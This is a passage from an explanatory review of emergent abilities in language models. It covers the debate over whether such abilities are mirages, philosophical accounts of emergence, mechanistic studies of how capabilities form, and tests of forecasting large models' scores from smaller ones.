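Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised the work under a heading saying that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. The paper is much more cautious. It says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

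### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had already made part of the argument in 2022. They warned that exact matching could make steady improvement look like emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss on the right answers fell even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. The two groups therefore agreed on more than the word "mirage" suggests, and disagreed mainly about the implications.

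Wei replied to critics in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that smooth improvement on some tasks does not establish it for all. When models had to transliterate text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even their loss on the right answers showed a large kink. On some other tasks, measures that give partial credit rose sharply at the same point as the strict measure. He also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Strict marking can't easily account for this pattern, since p^k always rises when p rises, so a falling score means that something about the models' answers has got worse.

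Other researchers have found abrupt changes on continuous measures. Du and colleagues still saw their loss threshold when they measured the probability of right answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports changes at the same point in several measures, including word length and vocabulary. It presents this as evidence of a real reorganisation, since a quirk of one measure is unlikely to affect the others too. But these were small models, and a change in vocabulary is very different from a useful or dangerous ability.

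*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking any claimed jump against different metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and against what is known about the mechanism. Subsets matter because averaging easy and hard questions together can create an apparent threshold that neither group shows.

Wei's other main point is that strict marking often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use to them. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. Long chains of reasoning are similar, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

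If a program runs only when every line is right, a steep rise in the share of working programs is a real change for the people who use them, whatever the per-token curve looks like. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether human judgement has such thresholds.

For forecasting, the most important reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that they found their smooth measures after the jumps were already known. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that their paper does not explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when. In that sense, Li said, the abilities are "still unpredictable".

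Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the strict one. To test this, he said, they would use only small models to extrapolate a large model's loss on the right answers, convert that loss into an exact-match score, and compare it with the large model's actual score. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. Barak adds that people may not know how to break a task into smoothly improving parts until some model has solved it.

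Critics have also argued that any jump would look smooth if developers trained enough intermediate sizes. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess at random and one with 1,000,001 to be right 90% of the time. Wei accepts this, but replies that the curve would still be flat below some size, and that extrapolating the flat part would not predict the rise. An ability that followed such a curve would be unpredicted without being sudden.

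### Emergence in philosophy and complexity science

Philosophers debated emergence long before language models existed, and their definitions depend less on how steep a graph is. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers systems made of many small parts that follow known rules. A large-scale feature of such a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules and the starting conditions, "but only by simulation". Even an unlimited intelligence would have to work through the steps.

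His main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows erratically and throws off smaller patterns. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

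The rules fully explain every step in this example, but nobody could predict the result without running the game. Training a language model seems similar. Developers know the rule that adjusts the parameters, but they know of no general way to predict the finished model's abilities from that rule and the training data without training the model and testing it. Knowing the training rule is therefore not enough to explain an ability in the sense a forecaster needs.

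Weak emergence still allows useful forecasts. Bedau points out that observers can discover statistical laws about weakly emergent features. By running many random starting patterns, they can measure how often a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid, soon appears. They can then predict how often gliders will appear in further random patterns, though not which patterns will produce them. The loss curve is roughly this kind of law. But the glider frequency need not hold for starting patterns that someone designs, since the designer can make gliders certain or impossible. A scaling law may likewise fail when a developer trains models differently.

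Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* argues that emergence requires both the lack of a shortcut and a compressible large-scale feature, meaning one with a description much shorter than a full list of its details. Without the second requirement, patternless noise might count as emergent.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from lower-level facts even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Nothing in the debate about benchmark scores requires strong emergence, since a model's answer to a sum follows from its parameters, its input and the arithmetic the computer performs. Better research on a model's workings might help people deduce a weakly emergent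 ability, but no amount of it would let them deduce a strongly emergent one. Chalmers also notes that weak emergence depends partly on the observer, because a result that surprises one person may be obvious to another.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter test. They argue that emergence in complexity science requires a new and simpler description of a system, one that predicts its behaviour without tracking its small parts. Engineers, for example, can use water's mass and pressure to predict its flow without following each molecule. For a language model, the simpler description would have to refer to structures inside the network, and the model would have to use those structures to perform the task. Neither surprise nor an abrupt rise in scores is enough. A computer program that works only once someone adds the final line also improves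 abruptly, but that would not count as emergence.

They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organisation that comes with scale, a sharp transition to a new organisation, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task on others. They doubt that jumps in benchmark scores resemble the boiling of water, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas a language model's "scale" covers a vast body of text and billions of interacting parameters. A jump in scores also does not show that anything inside the network has reorganised.

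The discussion of the model OthelloGPT by Krakauer and colleagues shows how demanding the test is. Its developers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a simpler description that the model developed itself. However, a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves. They conclude that the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models is suggestive but incomplete.

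Emergence in this strict sense would make forecasting easier. If researchers found a few internal quantities that determine whether a model can do multi-step arithmetic, they could track those quantities in small models and perhaps anticipate the ability. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, use "emergence" for abilities that extrapolation from small models fails to predict.

### Which sense matters for trust in forecasts

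Trust in a forecast depends most directly on whether the forecaster's method can predict the ability in question. The best evidence is how often the method has correctly predicted results that were not yet known. Neither a smooth curve drawn afterwards nor a sharp jump on a benchmark settles this. A regulator could prepare for models suddenly becoming able to break into computer networks if it knew the level of computing power at which this would happen, but it could still be surprised by a gradual improvement that nobody had thought to measure.

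Suddenness matters because it magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a future model will get each token right with probability 0.95, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97. If an answer is 10 tokens long and every token must be right, the forecast score is 60%, but the true score could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. A forecast can therefore be accurate for a smooth measure but much less accurate for the ability people care about, even when the formula connecting the two is exactly right.

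Forecasters who can't explain how a capability emerges will find it harder to know when a successful method will stop working. A forecaster who has correctly predicted several models' capabilities from per-token accuracy may be unable to tell, before testing the next model, whether a new stage of reinforcement learning has made the method unreliable.

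## What is known about how new capabilities form

Researchers have worked out in detail how small models do a few simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated phrase or adding numbers. They also have several theories of why abilities appear when they do. They can use some of this knowledge to predict the effects of changing a model's design, but they have found it harder to predict when a much larger model will gain a new ability.

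### Induction heads

A transformer processes text in layers, and many of its components are attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head gathers information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how attention heads let a model continue a repeated sequence. One of their examples was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" keeps recurring. Suppose a model has already processed "Dursleys" as two tokens, "Durs" and "leys", and now reaches "Durs" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

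1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "leys" now holds a record that "Durs" came just before.
2. At the second "Durs", a head in a later layer gives the most weight to positions whose record matches the current token, which leads it to "leys".
3. The later head copies "leys" forward, and this raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

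The later head is called an induction head. The procedure works even on random tokens because it relies on matching tokens, not on stored facts about words. It needs at least two layers because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

Olsson's group at Anthropic followed 34 models through training. They measured how much each model benefited from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this benefit rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed during the same period.

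The change appears as a small bump in the training loss curve, where the loss briefly falls faster than before or after. Because the loss is averaged over so many tokens, even a small bump indicates a widespread change. The change also made some predictions worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models became less likely to predict the "Potter" in "Mrs Potter".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the transformer so that heads could match against the previous token directly. This removes the need for the earlier head, so even a one-layer model should benefit from context. It did, and models with more layers improved earlier than usual. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared.

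The evidence is weaker for large models, where the researchers had no such tests and only 15 snapshots of training. They also acknowledge that models may learn something more general in this window, such as how to combine layers, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms.

Even this abrupt change may have gradual parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes experiments in which many heads developed the behaviour gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change. The experiments are from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024).

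Understanding the circuit therefore let researchers correctly predict which designs could have the ability, but they learned that the window opens at about 2.5 billion tokens only by watching models train. A developer can now expect induction heads to form very early in a large training run, but only because many earlier models have formed them.

### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

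*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that would explain both the smooth loss curve and the sudden abilities. It assumes that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which a model either has or lacks, that models learn the most useful units first, and that how often each unit is needed to predict text follows a power law.

The smooth curve follows in a few steps. Rank the skills from most to least common, and let the share of predictions that depend on skill number k be:

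p(k) = c / k^(α+1)

Here α is a positive number and c is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. On the predictions that depend on a skill, suppose the loss is u nats before the model learns it and v nats afterwards. Once the model has learned the n most common skills, its average loss is v, plus an extra u − v on every prediction that depends on a skill it lacks:

L(n) = v + (u − v) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

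If we replace the sum with an integral, the part in square brackets is about c/(α × n^α), so the loss above the floor v shrinks as a power of n. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so this loss also shrinks as a power of model size.

For example, suppose α is 1 and each skill lowers the loss on its own predictions by exactly one nat:

| Skills learned | Average loss above the floor (nats) | Drop from learning the next skill (nats) |
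|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 |

Each skill is learned all at once, but after the first few, the individual steps would be too small to see on a graph. Real models improve much more slowly than this. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models, so learning ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the loss above the floor.

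The first test of the theory used an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to classify whether three specific digits in a string of 100 binary digits included an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the average loss fell smoothly.

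Language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud's group looked at how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several. This is consistent with the theory if most predictions draw on many skills, though the researchers concede that smooth learning may be a simpler explanation. They also tried to measure how often skills are used by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the model seemed to use to predict them. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this is only a weak test.

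The theory also implies that loss should fall more slowly with the length of training than with the size of the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. A rival model in that paper, which makes the two exponents equal, seems closer to published results. But both the theory and the rival model predict no gain from size if the second most common skill is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. This prediction clearly disagrees with observation.

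Of the theories discussed here, this one comes closest to predicting when an ability will appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could estimate how often the ability would help to predict the training text. If a skill is useful once in every million tokens and models learn it after 10 billion tokens of training, they have needed about 10,000 examples. A skill that is useful once in every 100 million tokens should then need about a trillion tokens. But this assumes that the two skills are equally hard to learn, and that the forecaster can recognise the passages that call for each. It might be possible to count the sums in a body of text, but nobody knows how to count the passages that would help a model learn to plan a cyberattack.

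In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, each made up of many features. In their analysis, a network with room for N features keeps the N that score highest on frequency multiplied by importance to the task, so frequency alone does not determine what it learns. Small networks therefore use their capacity for common or simple tasks, however long they train.

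In one experiment, researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it each time it returned, then lost it because training on the common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates, and knowledge of the rare task could build up. The researchers then added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

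In the artificial setting, Huang and colleagues can calculate the width at which a network will learn a rare feature. To do the same for a language model, a forecaster would need to know the frequency and importance of every competing feature in its training text.

### Combinations of skills and percolation

Many useful abilities combine skills that a model may already have. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) takes the scaling law for loss as given and examines what it implies about skills, deliberately leaving aside how training works.

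Arora and Goyal (2023) treat text as a collection of short pieces, each requiring a random handful of skills to understand. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on multiple-choice questions about pieces that require that skill. Competence at a combination of skills is the success rate on pieces that require all of them. They assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the model's excess loss, which is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. Excess loss falls by about half when model size and data both grow tenfold. From these assumptions, they prove that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

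With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 420 trillion possible sets of four, roughly 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text. A model trained on that text that could handle even a tenth of these sets must be competent at combinations the text didn't contain. A forecaster therefore can't rule out an ability because the training data contains no examples of it.

The theory is much less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear. Its results are averages over random combinations of skills, and it does not require a list of those skills, so it can't single out one dangerous combination. It also predicts gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence".

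Percolation, an idea from physics and mathematics, shows how gradually adding connections can produce a sudden change. Suppose links are added between random pairs in a very large set of points. While the points average fewer than one link each, the largest connected group contains a negligible share of them. At an average of 1.1 links, it contains about 18% of the points, at 1.5 links about 58%, and at 2 links about 80%. Although each new link is like the ones before it, a task that requires getting from one point to another becomes possible for many pairs within a narrow range of the average number of links.

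*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this idea to transformers trained on a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. If learning a fact or relation is like adding a link, an ability that relies on chains of these links could spread suddenly while the model's knowledge grows steadily. The threshold is easy to calculate when links form at random, because mathematicians know exactly how such a network grows. For a frontier model, nobody has mapped the points and links or has good evidence that they connect at random.

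### Hidden progress before a jump

A model sometimes makes progress toward an ability for a long time before its answers improve. A clear example is grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

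The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out the finished model's method by examining its parameters. The model represents each number as an angle on a circle, so it adds two numbers by adding their angles, and going past the top of the circle starts again from zero. It does this at five frequencies, which correspond to different speeds of going around the circle. For each possible answer c to a + b, it then adds up waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the frequency. All five waves peak together at the right answer and partly cancel out at wrong answers. Removing any of the five frequencies made the model much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

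Nanda's group could then measure progress in earlier versions of the model. They tested how well the model did using only the five frequencies. They also removed those frequencies and tested each version on the training sums, which showed how far it depended on memorisation.

The model memorised the training sums in its first 1,400 passes. The method based on circles then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on new sums hardly changed during that time. Accuracy jumped only when a training rule that penalises large parameters caused the model to discard the memorised answers. Someone who had only tested the model would have seen almost no progress for about 8,000 passes.

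These measures would make good early warnings if the researchers hadn't needed the finished model to learn which five frequencies to track. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. With enough training data, the long delay disappears. Language models train on vastly more data and usually see most of it only a few times. Barez and colleagues say no study has shown that the numerical findings carry over to these models.

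In other cases, models do make progress that their test scores don't yet show. Barez and colleagues describe a study of models trained to fill in missing words. Attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before the models' scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still flat. Both cases suggest that warning signs exist, but researchers identified them by looking back over completed training runs.

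### Chance and the odds of success

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they rarely see how much the results depend on the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds. In one task, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

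At many sizes, models with the same design and data fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one with low scores. As the models grew, the share in the high cluster rose gradually, and so did the average score. But the most common score jumped at the size where the high cluster became larger than the low one. With one model per size, the researchers could get an abrupt curve or a smooth one by choosing different random seeds.

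If learning an ability depends partly on chance, a few training runs could easily mislead a forecaster. Suppose the chance of learning it is 10%, 20% and 30% at three model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 50% chance of seeing all three fail, and may wrongly conclude that the ability is still far off.

No model succeeded with fewer than three layers or, in a separate series, with fewer than two attention heads per layer. Most models succeeded only at larger sizes. So the size at which a single published model gains an ability may be well above the smallest size at which that ability is possible.

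Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, as would follow from the mirage argument. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any single token of the answer, and still found two clusters.

Training large language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team took Qwen2.5 models, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained them further. The new training text mixed news with MMLU questions, and the team used 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while others matched or beat the 25% expected from guessing. When the share of MMLU questions exceeded 20%, every version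 scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that point with a share of only 10%.

This shows that chance can matter in real language models, but mostly for learning an answer format, which is much simpler than the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. Resetting the last layers also differs from training from scratch. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of full training runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

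If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecast should give the odds that a model of each size will have an ability, not a single threshold. Researchers can estimate these odds for small models by training many of them, but a company that trains one very large model sees only one result.

### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds, and each run had 154 saved checkpoints.

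They used four simple tasks:

- copying the last token of a string that appeared earlier
- completing a word that had appeared earlier, such as "attention"
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something

An ability counted as present once the correct token was the model's most likely prediction. Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump was not an artifact of the strict scoring rule.

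To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded the attention pattern of each head in the later checkpoint. Then they reran the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later checkpoint and leaving its parameters unchanged. They did this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the right answer.

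Replacing the attention patterns of the earlier checkpoint's top 16 heads with the later one's recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed, but it was drawing information from the wrong tokens. No single head was responsible for the difference. On the copying task, for example, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the two heads in Olsson's circuit.

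This is strong evidence about what was holding the models back, because it comes from a direct intervention. But the intervention brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint, which for most of training is 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The replacement patterns also come from a model that already has the ability, so a forecaster wondering whether any model will ever gain it has no such patterns to use.

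The researchers then used artificial tasks to find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. In one, each output digit depended on a few of the input digits. With 8 input digits, the models learned every version of the task, but with 32 they failed at almost all but the simplest within 10,000 training steps. In another, the models had to work out the rule that updated a row of cells. With 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed attention toward the right cells, the models began learning almost immediately.

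Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because each new head is another chance to find the right pattern. That would explain why larger models gain these abilities sooner and more reliably. It also suggests that the thresholds for these abilities can move. When Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial data before ordinary text, the models tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier, but did not consistently learn to continue lists earlier. This result is tentative because it is based on only four seeds.

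All the Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are elementary. Even within one task, the models sometimes became able to solve different examples at different times. The researchers say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more complex abilities.

### Symbolic mechanisms and the variety of data

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) studies a simple kind of abstract reasoning. A model sees three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then has to complete another sequence with the same pattern. For instance, given "dog cat cat, sun moon", it should answer "moon".

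Li and Webb trained models from scratch and found a mechanism that works with the roles A and B, whatever tokens fill them. Some attention heads identify the pattern in the example, and later layers select the matching token from the new sequence. To check that a model used these roles, they replaced its internal representation of one role with that of the other and measured how often its answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give.

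The answer almost never switched in models trained on 200 examples, and always switched in those trained on 100,000 or more. Switching also depended on the variety of the data. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, 5% of answers switched when there were two rules and 95% when there were ten.

In one experiment, Li and Webb trained some models on data in which each token always played the same role, so the models could memorise which tokens were A and which were B. These models did very well on ordinary tests, but those with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. A forecaster who saw only the ordinary scores could not have told them apart from models that had learned the rule.

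The symbolic mechanism could also form after a model had become accurate. Some models with small vocabularies first solved the task using simpler statistics, then developed the mechanism quite suddenly when training continued long after their performance had levelled off. Their ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the change.

Li and Webb conclude that this mechanism forms because of the variety of the data, not the design of the network. They removed several features of the transformer that seemed important for symbolic reasoning, and the mechanism still formed, as it did in a much simpler network without attention. Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, found that design strongly affected how fast models learned their artificial tasks, and sometimes whether they learned them at all. Both findings can be right because the tasks are different, but a forecaster can't assume that either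 holds for a new ability.

### From small models to frontier systems

The largest model in Baherwani and colleagues' study took about 7 × 10^20 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The largest training runs today have probably used more than 100,000 times as many. The tasks in the Pythia experiments were also much simpler. The right answer was a single token, whereas a frontier model that breaks into a computer network may have to write code, interpret error messages and change its plan over many hours.

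Such an ability probably depends on many mechanisms. Even if each formed suddenly, the whole ability might improve gradually, or it might not appear until the last essential mechanism had formed. None of these experiments studied reinforcement learning.

Mechanisms can also differ between small and large models that do similar tasks. Earlier research on pretrained language models found attention heads that identify abstract roles, followed by two other kinds of head that reason about the roles and turn them back into tokens. Li and Webb's small models developed the first kind of head but used a different procedure in place of the other two. A warning sign based on the small models' procedure might therefore miss the same ability in a large model.

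Even a complete explanation of how an ability works may not help predict when it will appear. Nanda and colleagues could describe their model's method of addition almost exactly, but they could not predict when a new training run would reach the jump in performance. Someone who has seen many models form induction heads can predict roughly when the next model will form them, even without knowing what the heads do.

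To use a new ability's mechanism to predict when it will appear, a forecaster would need to identify the ability's parts before any model had the whole, measure how far each had developed, and know how much development was enough. Measures that don't depend on a particular mechanism might avoid some of this work. One such measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates how freely a model's parameters can change without raising its loss. It changes at the same points in training as some known internal transitions, but Barez and colleagues report that researchers have only matched these changes to transitions afterwards and have not yet used the coefficient to predict one.

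## Tests of predicting capabilities from smaller models

Forecasters cannot yet use knowledge of mechanisms to predict when a new ability will appear, but they can try to predict a large model's test scores from those of smaller models. In the many tests of this published since 2023, some predictions were within a percentage point of the true score, and others were off by more than 80 points.

These figures mean little unless we know how demanding each test was. The researchers usually made their predictions after the large model already existed. They left its scores out of the fit and checked how well the fitted curve predicted them. This kind of held-out test is useful, but the researchers can see the scores while they choose a formula and decide which data to use, so the method may suit that model better than the next one.

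The results of these tests depend partly on how researchers choose the tasks. If they exclude every task with erratic scores, their average error describes only the tasks with steadier scores. It also matters whether the smaller models could already do the task, because a forecast gives warning of a new ability only if it predicts when a flat performance curve will start to rise.

### GPT-4's coding score

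Besides GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI predicted how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short program in Python. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power:

average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

C is computing power, and α and k are fitted positive constants. The left side falls toward zero as pass rates approach 100%.

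Taking the logarithm before averaging gives hard problems more weight. If a model passes each of two problems in half of its attempts, the average is about 0.69. If it passes one problem 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average is about 1.20, although half of all its attempts succeed in both cases. An accurate forecast of this average therefore leaves some doubt about what share of all attempts will succeed.

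OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one with a published graph, was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

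OpenAI made this prediction in advance, over a very large range of computing power. However, a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the formula applies only to problems that every model used to fit it solves at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI suspected that the same relationship held for every problem in the set, but could not measure the very low pass rates needed to test this. The result is good evidence that one developer can predict how a weak skill will improve, but it is not evidence about skills that the smaller models lacked.

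OpenAI also described a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The task, called hindsight neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on. The model reads about a gamble, including the odds and the outcome, and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. Taking a bet with terrible odds is a bad decision even if the bet wins. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's models grew, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

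OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. Few later tests have registered their predictions before training.

### PassUntil and Llama 3

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), by Shengding Hu and colleagues, introduced PassUntil, a method for estimating very low pass rates. A model keeps attempting a problem until it succeeds, and the number of attempts is used to estimate the pass rate. This gives forecasters a nonzero estimate for rare skills that a small test would record as zero.

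Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the team used these finer measurements to predict how well it would write code. The prediction was off by only 0.05%. On some other tasks, performance accelerated as models grew, rising faster than the standard formula predicts. These curves had no sudden jumps, but a forecaster who fitted the formula to the smaller models would have predicted too low a score. Measuring rare successes precisely does not reveal the shape of the rest of the curve. PassUntil also takes more computation as successes get rarer, and it cannot help if a model never succeeds.

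Meta took a different approach with Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models. The company first used computing power to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then converted this loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the method extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude of computing power and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

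This is an impressive range, but Meta published the forecast together with the result. It had also fitted the S-shaped curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, some of which could already answer many of the questions. The forecasters therefore knew roughly how loss translated into scores well beyond the level their small models had reached, which is information nobody has for an ability that no model has shown.

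### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Converting loss into a score is harder than the Llama 3 result suggests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed the calculation step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The team included all three researchers who had made the mirage argument a year earlier.

A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other option, so its score also depends on how it distributes probability among the wrong answers. For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it gives three wrong answers 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if it gives one of them the remaining 0.6.

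This can make a score erratic even as the model steadily improves. Here is an invented example with one question and three sizes of model. The probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model also gives some probability to text other than the four answers.

| Model | Correct answer | Most tempting wrong answer | Other two answers together | Correct answer's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
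| Small | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 40% | Right |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% | Right |

The probability of the correct answer rises at each step, but the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer has risen faster. This might happen if the model has learned what kind of answer fits the question, but not yet which one is correct.

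Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with computing power (above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation). That fell to 40% of the questions when they used the correct answer's share of the probability among the available answers, and fell further when they recorded only whether the model was right. The Brier score, which had made apparent jumps disappear in the mirage paper, did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the wrong answers.

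These disturbances don't necessarily cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the result only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer. So a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together. But even when the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

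They measured correlations and made no forecasts. Their results explain why a score can't be worked out from the loss on correct answers alone, but a forecaster might avoid this problem by fitting a curve to the scores themselves.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Researchers disagree about how often such curves work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had related models' scores to their loss with a simple formula. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the formula closely. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped abruptly, varied too much to fit or had no visible trend.

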